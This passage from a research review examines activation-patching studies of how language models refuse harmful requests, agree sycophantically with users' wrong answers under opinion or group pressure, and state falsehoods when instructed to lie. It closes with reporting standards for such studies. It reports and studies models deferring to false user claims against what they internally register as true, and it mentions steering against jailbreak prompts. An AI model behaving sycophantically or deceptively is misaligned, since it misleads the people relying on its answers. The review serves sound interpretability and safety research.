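Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the training method changes how a model refuses. They trained each of the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. The first, supervised fine-tuning, has the model imitate good replies. The second is supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third, ORPO, is a form of preference optimization that shows the model a preferred and a rejected reply to each prompt.

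They tested all nine models on the same 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, taken from earlier work on refusal by Arditi and colleagues. They patched activations from the harmless prompt into the harmful run and measured the change in logit difference (the logit of the most likely refusal token minus that of the most likely compliance token). They normalized the result as in the three-run procedure, so 1 means the patch fully turned refusal into compliance. A negative effect means the component had been suppressing refusal.

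Llama gave the clearest differences.

- With supervised fine-tuning, the largest effect came from one attention head in layer 30, at −0.33.
- Added reasoning shifted the largest effect to the MLP in layer 31, at +0.90, and reduced the head's to −0.20.
- ORPO spread smaller effects over several MLPs, and the head's effect was −0.15.

In Gemma, every tested component had a similar effect after plain fine-tuning and ORPO, between +0.24 and +0.47, but with added reasoning the effects were uneven and MLPs dominated. In Qwen, the MLPs mattered more than the heads under all three methods. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, as well as the data, changes how a model computes a refusal.

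Holding the prompts fixed is a strength of this design, since a difference between two models can't come from the wording of the prompts alone. But the same pair of prompts can be a different contrast for different models, because some of them refuse many harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, the fine-tuned Qwen refused 62.4%, the version with reasoning 24.0% and the ORPO version 32.0%. If a model also tends to refuse the harmless prompt in a pair, the difference in refusal between the two prompts is smaller, which leaves less for patching to change. In one Gemma model, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance between two runs under matched settings. Nguyen and colleagues report this and warn that it can affect the normalized effects.

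The models differ in two ways besides their training method. Gemma and Qwen models trained with reasoning write it out before they reply, and the researchers had to remove it to tell refusals from answers. By the time the reply begins, the text already contains a judgment of whether the request is harmful, so some of the distinctive MLP pattern may reflect the model processing that judgment. The ORPO models also trained on a different set of prompts, 11,179 instead of 20,000, because the method needs a rejected reply for each prompt.

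Nguyen and colleagues tested the stability of their component rankings by resampling the 256 pairs. In Gemma, the rank correlation was 0.93 with added reasoning but 0.45 for plain fine-tuning and 0.39 for ORPO. Chance can explain the low correlations, since it affects the order of components with nearly equal effects. As in the study of detection heads, resampling can't reveal a confound that all the pairs share.

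The patching used only one set of pairs. The closest thing to an independent test is a steering experiment on 250 jailbreak prompts. Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction either at the five layers with the largest patching effects or at the five layers where the direction was largest relative to typical activations. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering at the layers with the largest patching effects lowered the success rate of attacks by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 18.8 at the other five. In fine-tuned Qwen, the reductions were 10.8 and 28.2 points. The layers with the largest patching effects were therefore not the best places to influence refusal on new prompts. A plausible reason is that they lie near the end of the model. Replacing a state close to the output has a large effect whatever the earlier layers did, but little computation remains for an added direction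 to influence.

### Sycophancy with and without a stated opinion

A sycophantic model agrees with the user at the expense of the truth. The simplest contrast compares a question alone with the same question plus the user's opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and adds a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", in which the stated answer is always wrong. Seven models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average.

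To find where this happens, Wang and colleagues first used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at a middle layer into token scores, as if the model stopped there. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two versions of the question diverged in layers 16 to 19, and by about layer 19 the wrong answer scored higher than the correct one. They then patched one layer in each direction. Putting the plain activation into the opinion run reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

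They patched layer 32 in Llama, the last of its 32 layers, and layer 27 in Qwen, because the model's predictions under the two prompts differed most there. A state that late already contains almost everything that will determine the answer, so replacing it would produce the other run's answer for almost any pair of prompts with different answers. The experiment confirms that the answer passes through the end of the model, but the more interesting claim, that the user's opinion takes over around layer 19, still rests on the logit lens.

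The plain prompt is also a loose match for the opinion prompt, because it is shorter, has no first-person statement, and doesn't single out any of the four letters. A model that merely tends to repeat a letter it has just read would look sycophantic in this comparison. Wang and colleagues changed "I believe" to "They believe" and attributed the opinion to an expert other than the user. The first-person version produced 13.6% more sycophancy on average, so at least some of the effect depends on who holds the opinion. But much of the agreement remained when the opinion belonged to somebody else. Claims of expertise, from beginner to professor, changed the sycophancy rate by no more than 4.4% in any model.

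They compared the model's internal representations under these other framings but did not patch between them. The "They believe" and "I believe" prompts name the same wrong letter, so any drop in sycophancy from patching the first into the second would have come from the change in whose opinion it was.

### Group pressure under two framings and five levels of consensus

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, ran the most varied set of patching contrasts on sycophancy. They studied the effect of arguments for a wrong answer that come from other models rather than a user. Llama-3.1-8B first answered 400 humanities questions from MMLU, giving the right answer a probability above 0.8 on each. It then saw the same questions with arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer, followed by a line saying that all three agreed. The average probability of the right answer fell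 by 0.764.

Kumarappan and Mujoo patched the residual stream from the clean run into the pressured run, one layer at a time. Patching had no effect up to layer 12, restored 0.289 of the lost probability at layer 14 and 0.668 at layer 16, and restored almost all of it from layer 18 onward. They conclude that the pressure causes this loss in layers 14 to 18. The range was the same in Mistral-7B, and for science and computing questions in Llama.

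Changing the contrast did not change the range of layers over which restoration rose. Kumarappan and Mujoo put four models' arguments into the prompt, had zero to four of them argue for the wrong answer, and placed the text either in the user's message or in the assistant's own earlier turns. They used 400 questions in each of the ten conditions. Restoration rose through layers 14 to 18 wherever the pressure worked, but the size of the rise varied with the condition. With the arguments in the user's message, patching restored a lot only when the four models were close to unanimous, whereas a majority was enough when the arguments were in the assistant's turns.

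The main finding is that the two cases agree about the layers. The difference in heights is less informative, because Kumarappan and Mujoo report the gain in probability without dividing it by the amount lost. When three of the four models were wrong, the pressure shifted 12.75% of questions toward the wrong answer if it appeared in the user's message and 60.25% if it appeared in the assistant's turns, as measured from the activations at layer 25. Patching can restore only what the pressure has taken away, so the effect is smaller for the user's message because the pressure there was weaker.

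#### A possible confound

In two of the ten conditions, the arguments from all four models support the right answer, so there is no pressure to undo. In the other eight, the prompt contains at least one argument for a wrong letter, while the clean activation comes from a model about to give the right one. Patching may therefore work by bringing in the right answer rather than by removing the pressure.

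Kumarappan and Mujoo also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the model's answer from its activations on prompts without pressure. The probes were 40.8% accurate at layer 14 and 79.5% accurate at layer 19, compared with 25% for guessing. These are nearly the same layers in which the pressure appears to act, so they may well be where this model settles on an answer to any multiple-choice question, with or without pressure.

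A second intervention also produced a different result than patching did. Kumarappan and Mujoo took the 100 features at layer 19 that pressure changed most and reset them to their averages on clean prompts. On 50 questions, this lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 21.9 percentage points but raised that of the right answer by only 3.5. Most of the difference went to the other two wrong answers. This may be because the clean run's activation contains the answer to the current question, while an average over many questions doesn't. It could also be because the 100 features are only part of the layer.

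A control without any pressure would show whether the restoration in layers 14 to 18 depends on pressure. The clean prompt and the counterfactual would contain the same question with its options in a different order, so only the correct letter would change. If patching those layers still restored the clean answer, that would suggest they are involved in answering in general. Kumarappan and Mujoo don't report such a test.

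#### A better-matched donor

They did try a second donor prompt, in which one of the three models argues for the right answer. This prompt has the same length, layout and speakers as the pressured one, and differs in what one of the models says. Patching it into layers 14 to 18 of the fully pressured run raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.176 to 0.599, which was 73% as effective as patching from the clean prompt. The reverse patch, from the fully pressured run into the run with a dissenter, lowered the probability from 0.842 to 0.595.

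This control shows that the effect doesn't depend on comparing a long prompt full of arguments with a short one that has none. It doesn't address the concern about letters, because the dissenter names the right answer. A dissenter who only stated the answer provided 80% to 90% as much protection as one who argued for it. The results were similar for pressure toward a wrong answer. The single line "The correct answer is X", with no other models in the prompt, moved 64% of questions toward the wrong answer, while a line claiming that three models agreed moved 30.25%. For this model, much of what looks like conformity to a group may be acceptance of whatever answer the prompt states.

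There is less evidence about pressure from a single user. On calculation questions, patching again identified layers 14 to 18. Kumarappan and Mujoo did not patch on humanities questions. For those, an appendix reports that the wrong answer overtakes the correct one at layer 27, but the main results list no such point. Their claim that one circuit handles both kinds of pressure is therefore based on 50 science questions.

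### Wrong opinions against right ones

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, keeps the opinion in both prompts and changes whether it is right. The user says "I believe the answer is" followed by a right or a wrong answer, then asks "Am I correct?" Both prompts state an opinion in the same words, which removes several of the confounds above. However, the contrast now finds components that respond to the opinion being false. A model that agrees with everyone says yes to both prompts, so patching would miss whatever makes it agree.

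This suits Pandey's argument that sycophantic models register the error and agree anyway. To support it, Pandey compared the sycophancy contrast with a factual test in which the model judges whether a statement is true or false. If the same heads distinguish true from false in both, the model recognizes falsehood under pressure from a user the same way it ordinarily does.

On three models, Pandey patched one head at a time for each contrast and compared the two sets of effects.

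| Model | Pairs of prompts | Correlation between the two contrasts | Top 15 heads in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30 | 0.93 | 11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 0.78 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 150 | 0.49 | 3 |

All three overlaps are well above what chance would produce, which is about 0.2 heads for Llama and up to one for the others. But the agreement is weakest in the largest model. It is unclear whether size is the reason, because there is only one model of each size, each from a different developer.

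Pandey reports much broader agreement across twelve models with up to 72 billion parameters, where the two contrasts had 40% to 87% of their top heads in common. Pandey ranked these heads by how much their outputs differed between the two prompts, which takes less compute than patching. But a head's output can differ greatly without affecting the answer. On the three models where Pandey could check, the correlation between this measure and the patching effects was between 0.41 and 0.61. The twelve-model result therefore shows that the same heads respond to falsehood in both settings, but it is weaker evidence about which of them affect the answer.

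Tracing edges gave far higher correlations than patching heads, at least 0.97 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.988 in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. These figures may partly reflect a few very strong edges, which can produce a high correlation on their own.

#### Taking truth out of the contrast

The most useful control removes the feature that the two contrasts have in common. On Gemma-2-2B, the sycophancy and fact-checking contrasts shared 13 of their top 15 heads. Replacing fact-checking with another task that required judging correctness also gave an overlap of 13. When the replacement task did not require judging correctness, the overlap fell to 5, about what Pandey found for unrelated contrasts such as the topic or mood of a text. The overlap therefore depends on the contrast between right and wrong, and isn't just due to some heads being active in every task. This control was run on only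 one small model, using the measure that takes less compute.

Pandey also tested opinions with no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Many of the same heads responded, but they wrote something different into the residual stream. The direction for agreeing with opinions was nearly orthogonal to the one for factual correctness. Zeroing the shared heads increased the preference for agreeing in Gemma-2-2B and reduced it in Llama-3.3-70B. A finding about sycophancy on facts therefore can't be generalized to all sycophancy, even within one model.

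#### Zeros against averages

In Pandey's best-known result, zero-ablating the 13 common heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the sycophancy rate from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the fact-checking task went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference rather than knowledge.

On Qwen3-8B, which initially agreed with the user in every case, zeroing the common heads had the opposite effect, lowering the rate by 61 percentage points. Replacing the same heads with their averages changed nothing. Pandey attributes this null result to the 100% ceiling, but the rate could still fall, as it did with zeroing. Qwen3-8B's factual accuracy stayed at 50%, the level expected from guessing on true-or-false questions, so it doesn't show whether the heads hold knowledge. The claim about deference rests mainly on Gemma and on zeroing, which can push a model into states it never normally enters.

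Redundancy is a problem again in the largest models. In two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, Pandey restored the clean activations of all the common heads together, which recovered about 13% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. Restoring random heads recovered almost nothing. But replacing the common heads' activations with their averages did no more harm than doing the same to random heads. Pandey concludes that at this size the common heads are sufficient but not necessary, presumably because other heads can do the same work.

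### Lying on instruction

Pandey calls the fact-checking contrast "lying", but only in the sense that the model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. A separate contrast comes closer to deception because it involves making a false statement rather than judging one. One prompt tells the model that it is a dishonest assistant and should lie by asserting a given wrong answer, while the other tells it that it is an honest assistant and should answer truthfully.

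In this pair, the dishonest prompt contains the false answer and the honest prompt contains no answer, so a head that copies the answer from the prompt will behave differently in the two runs, as will a head that responds to the word "lie". A closer match would give the same false answer in both prompts and change only "dishonest" and "lie", so that the runs differ in whether the model was told to use that answer.

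Across seven models, Pandey counted how many of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for judging facts, and how many were top heads for lying on instruction.

| Model | Heads in each top list | In common with judging facts | In common with instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 | 11 |
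| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 | 20 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 | 26 |

All of these overlaps are several times higher than chance. But in four of the seven models, moving from judging facts to telling lies cut the overlap by about half or more. Only Qwen3-8B kept all of it. In the two contrasts that match best, the model judges whether a given answer is right. The contrast in which the model produces a falsehood matches less well. Some heads may still serve all three purposes, as the edge results for Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4 suggest. But the claim that sycophancy and lying share one circuit is considerably better supported for recognizing falsehoods than for telling them.

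Instructed lies are also easy to study because the researcher knows when the model will lie. A model that deceives to reach a goal, without being told to, might use different components, and none of these contrasts tests whether it does.

### How much each finding has been tested

The table lists the patching evidence only, and leaves out measurements in which the researchers compared activations without replacing any.

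| Finding | Models patched | A second contrast? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection heads influence refusal heads | Six, 4B to 8B | No |
| Training methods change which components produce refusals | Three base models, 8B and 9B, each trained three ways | No |
| A user's opinion overrides the answer late in the model | Two, 7B and 8B | No |
| Group pressure acts in layers 14 to 18 | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Yes, on Llama: two framings, five levels of consensus and a second donor |
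| The same heads respond to falsehood with and without a user's opinion | Three head by head, 1.5B to 8B; larger models by edges or as a set | Yes: facts, user opinions and instructed lies |

Both refusal findings come from a single kind of contrast, in which harm and refusal change together. They may well hold under other contrasts, since the swaps have large effects in most of the models. But the term "refusal circuit" is not yet fully justified, and won't be until someone patches between refused and answered prompts that are equally harmful.

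The sycophancy findings have had more varied tests. The layers involved stayed the same when the pressure reached the model in a different way, but moving the pressure from facts to matters of taste changed the heads' outputs and their effect on the answer. So the layers in which pressure acts seem robust to the form of the prompt, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, while the label "sycophancy" covers more than one mechanism.

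The largest model in which individual heads have been patched on more than one of these contrasts has 8 billion parameters, and the agreement there was already much weaker than in the small models. Above 14 billion parameters, Pandey could patch only whole groups of heads or their direct effects on the output, because a full sweep of the heads took too much computing time.

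## What a patching study should report

Suppose researchers write in an abstract, "We identify the refusal circuit of an 8-billion-parameter chat model, 12 attention heads that make it decline harmful requests." This invented study resembles real ones. The researchers found the heads by comparing requests such as "Write a message that threatens my coworker" and "Write a message that thanks my coworker". Readers could be misled in several ways: the description of the ablation may be incomplete, another sample of prompts might give other heads, "the refusal circuit" may overstate what the experiment showed, and the two requests differ in more than harmfulness. Researchers have proposed standards for each of these problems, but none covers them all.

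### Describing the ablation and fixing the inputs

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to state more clearly what they claim about a circuit. If a paper leaves out one of their six choices, readers may not know what the experiment tested. For example, "We patched the 12 heads" doesn't specify the direction of patching. Direction and location combine into four tests, and a different result would support the circuit in each.

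| Prompt the model reads | What the researcher replaces | Result that supports the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit, with counterfactual activations | The behavior disappears |
| Counterfactual | The circuit, with clean activations | The behavior returns |
| Clean | Everything else, with counterfactual activations | The behavior remains |
| Counterfactual | Everything else, with clean activations | The behavior stays absent |

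Restoring the circuit and replacing everything else both test whether the circuit can produce the behavior. Restoring the circuit is the easier test to pass, because the restored activations can still reach the output through components outside the circuit. A circuit that lacks an important later component might therefore pass the first test but fail the second.

An exact description of the inputs lets another team repeat the experiment and notice such differences. It doesn't make the contrast a good one, since researchers can describe a badly matched pair exactly.

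Benchmarks go further and supply the pairs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB, which gives every prompt one fixed counterfactual. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and the organizers scored them all with the same kind of replacement, so entrants couldn't pick a counterfactual that favored their own method. The organizers also kept a private test set, whose IOI sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. A circuit that worked only for familiar names would therefore have scored badly. But the scores don't show whether another counterfactual would have changed the ranking.

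### Repeating the search and allowing for chance

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting how much the circuits overlap and how much their error varies. They tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, though their own circuits averaged well below that. In the refusal study, resampling would reveal heads that were selected only because of the particular prompts sampled.

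They also want researchers to justify their settings and test alternatives. On the Greater-Than task, they changed both the replacement value and the way the method combined scores across prompts in an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters. One combination of settings produced a circuit with 28 edges, and the other produced one with 10. The reported overlap works out to only three shared edges, yet the circuits disagreed with the full model at similar rates, on 19% and 20% of prompts. A reader who saw only one circuit and its error rate would have no reason to suspect the other existed.

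Researchers shouldn't reject a circuit for overlap below 0.8 without a transfer test, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits with much lower overlap. High overlap also doesn't rule out a confound that every pair shares, such as a topic that changes along with the harm.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) covers studies in which researchers test many hypotheses and look at the results as they arrive. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes one test and a sample size chosen in advance. If a researcher checks after every 100 prompts and stops once the interval looks favorable, the risk of a wrong conclusion rises above 5%.

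Asiaee first requires the researcher to define the score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. For patching, the score on each prompt is the normalized effect, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. If the sample size is fixed in advance, an interval that extends ε on either side of the average, with at most a probability δ of missing the true value, requires

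$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

prompts. With both ε and δ at 0.05, that is 738 prompts. A researcher who scans all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and wants the same guarantee for all of them together can divide δ by 144, which raises the requirement to 1,732 prompts per head.

Asiaee uses confidence sequences to allow repeated checking. A confidence sequence gives an interval for every sample size, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value. The simplest kind allows an error probability of 6δ/(π²*n*²) at sample size *n*, which adds up to δ = 0.05 over all *n*. Another kind narrows faster when scores vary little. It needed 102 prompts to establish that a 13-head IOI circuit recovers at least 90% of the logit difference on average, while the simplest kind needed 1,875.

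These guarantees cover only errors due to chance. Asiaee acknowledges that they can't show whether the metric captures the mechanism, and recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions. In one of the paper's experiments, a pruned image classifier agreed with the original 99% of the time when the test swapped each remaining hidden unit with probability 0.1, but only 69% of the time when the probability was 0.5. Both estimates are sound, but they measure agreement under different intervention distributions.

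Clipping can also hide a problem, because it gives a perfect score to a circuit that regularly overshoots the full model. Miller and colleagues treat overshooting in the IOI circuit as a sign that something is missing. Researchers who clip their scores should also publish the unclipped ones.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) sorts causal claims into three levels. An associational claim might be that certain activations predict refusal, an interventional claim that changing them changes how often the model refuses, and a counterfactual claim that changing them would have changed the reply to one particular prompt. In the paper's refusal example, an intervention supports the claim that changing a layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is "the" refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks.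 By this standard, the phrase "the refusal circuit" in the invented abstract is too strong.

A language model rated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, with some human checking, and judged that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method allowed. This figure depends heavily on the rater, since seven models given identical instructions produced figures from 34% to 66%. It also covers only how the claims are worded, not whether the findings are true.

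The paper's instructions for raters treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but its checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as an associational one. A list of approved verbs is therefore weak protection, and readers learn more from a sentence that states the intervention and its result.

Joshi and colleagues also hold that necessity is a counterfactual claim, which ordinary patching results can't establish. This is less of an obstacle in a neural network, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation replaced and see exactly what would have happened. Like any patching result, this one holds only for the replacement value used, so the paper has to report that value.

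Every patching experiment gives interventional evidence, so the three levels don't separate good contrasts from bad ones. Joshi and colleagues address contrasts separately, in an argument about labels. If honesty and formality vary together in a set of prompts, a feature that tracks one will also track the other, and researchers could give it either name. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing the label on several sets of prompts, including some in which honesty and formality vary separately.

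### A control for the variable itself

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes the most demanding standard. Each positive result needs a control that resembles the real intervention as closely as possible but carries no information about the variable under study. Only the part of the effect that exceeds the control's effect counts as evidence.

The paper tests whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question comes with a cue, a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. In three models, the cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The prompt then gives that option as the model's answer and asks why the model chose it. The model might base its explanation on the cue or invent a reason from the answer alone.

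Nearly all of the effect of ordinary patching came from inserting activations from another run, whichever option the cue named. Patching activations from the answering run into the explanation run shifted the model's predictions at the start of the explanation by 0.194 on the paper's scale. That result alone seemed to favor the cue, but activations from a run in which the expert endorsed a different option shifted the predictions by 0.189.

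Eftekharizadeh also fitted directions in the residual stream that track which option the cue names, then erased them. In Llama-3.2-3B, this had a small but clear effect, larger than erasing a random direction with similar statistics. As a stricter control, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels and fitted a direction by the same procedure. Erasing that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on the right labels.

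A comparable control for the refusal study would patch in the 12 heads' outputs from a different harmful request that the model also refuses. If this also lowered the refusal score, part of the original effect would come from disturbing the heads rather than from removing information about harm.

One of the four models, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard on one type of intervention. That intervention had about 0.05% of the effect of changing the cue itself. It also changed the activations roughly three times as much as the scrambled control and twelve times as much as the random one. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass but concludes that this difference in the size of the activation changes prevents a clear causal interpretation.

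#### A counterfactual that changes two things

Eftekharizadeh admits that the paper's counterfactual changes two things at once. It moves the cue to another wrong option but keeps the answer under discussion the same, so the cue names a different option and also goes from agreeing with the answer to contradicting it. The design can't separate these changes, so Eftekharizadeh claims only to have tested sensitivity to both together.

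Another contrast could separate them. If a question has at least three wrong options and the model's stated answer is A, the cue could change from B to C. Both cues would contradict the stated answer and would differ only in the option they name.

### One fixed counterfactual or several

Fixed counterfactuals keep benchmark scores comparable, but using only one fixed choice can hide how much the result depends on that choice. Méloux and colleagues, Asiaee, and Joshi and colleagues therefore all recommend varying some part of the comparison.

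Seth and colleagues built the many-contrast approach into their software. It can test a circuit on paraphrases and added distracting sentences, which keep the answer the same, and on swapped names, words or roles, which are meant to change it. It reports each result separately instead of averaging them. By default, the software drops pairs whose prompts differ in length, so different contrasts may cover different prompts.

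Using several contrasts takes more work, because each needs new pairs, checks and model runs. It also gives researchers more results to choose from. With ten independent contrasts, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 40%.

A patching study should report the results for every contrast the researchers tried, not only the favorable one. Statistical correction solves only part of the problem of selective reporting, because a component can really matter under one contrast and not under another. If researchers report only the favorable contrast, collecting more data will just make the result look more certain.

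#### Whether preregistration would settle it

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, methods and decision rules before seeing the results. Eftekharizadeh did something close to this, using 500 questions to develop the method and fix the remaining choices, then analyzing a separate test set once. This was useful in Llama-3.2-1B, where one effect was 0.0018 on the earlier questions, with an interval that excluded zero, but −0.0006 on the test set, with an interval that included zero.

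Setting the protocol in advance also locked in the flawed counterfactual. Preregistration stops researchers from switching to a more favorable contrast later, but it doesn't make the original contrast a good one.

Researchers could resolve more of the disagreement by declaring a set of contrasts between original and counterfactual inputs before looking at the test prompts. The set would include one main contrast, preferably one that other studies use, and at least one more that addresses a specific weakness of the main one. Researchers would report every result, including those from contrasts they tried and dropped. The main contrast would keep studies comparable, while the others would show how far the finding depends on it. Benchmarks could support this practice by supplying two fixed counterfactuals for each prompt.

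To limit the extra work, researchers could search for the circuit under the main contrast and only test it under the others. This would miss components that matter only under the other contrasts, but it would show whether the claimed circuit still works. Full preregistration seems most worthwhile for claims that people will rely on, such as a claim that a safety mechanism is robust. Neither practice helps if nobody thinks of the contrast that matters, so outside researchers also need enough detail to propose one.

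### A short reporting list

The list below combines published recommendations with inferences from the evidence on patching. The last column separates them.

| What to report | Why it matters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast, as a "rather than" sentence | Two studies of one behavior may be answering different questions | Asiaee and Joshi and colleagues ask for a precise target; the "rather than" form is an inference |
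| Several example pairs, and how many pairs the researchers dropped | Readers may spot a difference that the researchers overlooked | Inference |
| What the two prompts share, and what else differs | Patching misses components that respond alike to both prompts, and extra differences allow other explanations | Eftekharizadeh for reporting mismatches; listing what the prompts share is an inference |
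| The replacement value and the dataset behind it | A head can seem useless against one average and essential against another | Miller and colleagues |
| The direction, and whether the patch covers the circuit or everything else | Noising and denoising can find different components | Miller and colleagues; Heimersheim and Nanda |
| The metric, with an interval from prompts not used in the search | The same patch can look strong on one metric and weak on another, and a search can fit its own sample | Asiaee for the interval; Eftekharizadeh for separate test data |
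| Results under at least one other defensible contrast | The finding may depend on a detail of the first one | Méloux and colleagues for varying the counterfactual; the minimum of one more is an inference |

Here, a contrast is "defensible" if a critic of the claim would accept it as a fair test. If the criticism is that harm and refusal always change together, rewording the same pairs wouldn't address it.

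### The refusal claim rewritten

In the invented study, the researchers want to explain why the model refuses to write a threatening message but agrees to write a friendly one. Both prompts ask for a message to a coworker and are the same length. They differ in harmfulness, topic and the model's reply. The researchers wrote 240 new pairs for the test and dropped 40 because the model refused both requests or answered both.

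They use noising, replacing the outputs of the 12 heads as the model reads the harmful request with those from the harmless request in the same pair. The metric is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Here" at the start of the reply. On average, the patch closes 80% of the gap between the two requests. Asiaee's formula gives an interval of about 10 percentage points either way for 200 pairs. The rate of actual refusals falls from 98% to 24%. Patching in outputs from a different harmful request closes only 3% of the gap, so disturbing the heads explains little of the effect by itself.

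The second contrast removes harm. Both prompts begin with an instruction to decline questions about cooking. One then asks how long to boil rice, and the other asks how long to water grass. The model declines only the question about rice. Here the same patch closes 10% of the gap and lowers the refusal rate from 97% to 94%.

The original sentence in the abstract was:

> We identify the refusal circuit of an 8-billion-parameter chat model, 12 attention heads that make it decline harmful requests.

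With these results, it would become:

> In one 8-billion-parameter chat model, we replaced the outputs of 12 attention heads on harmful requests with their outputs on matched harmless ones. This closed 80% of the gap in refusal score between the harmful and harmless requests. When the model declined harmless questions because of an instruction, the same method closed only 10% of the gap. The heads contribute to refusals of the harmful requests we tested, but we found little sign that they contribute to refusals in general.

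If the second figure had also been close to 80%, the researchers could have written that the heads contribute to refusal both when a request is harmful and when the model is instructed to refuse. To call the heads "the refusal circuit", they would also have had to show that no other heads perform the same function.
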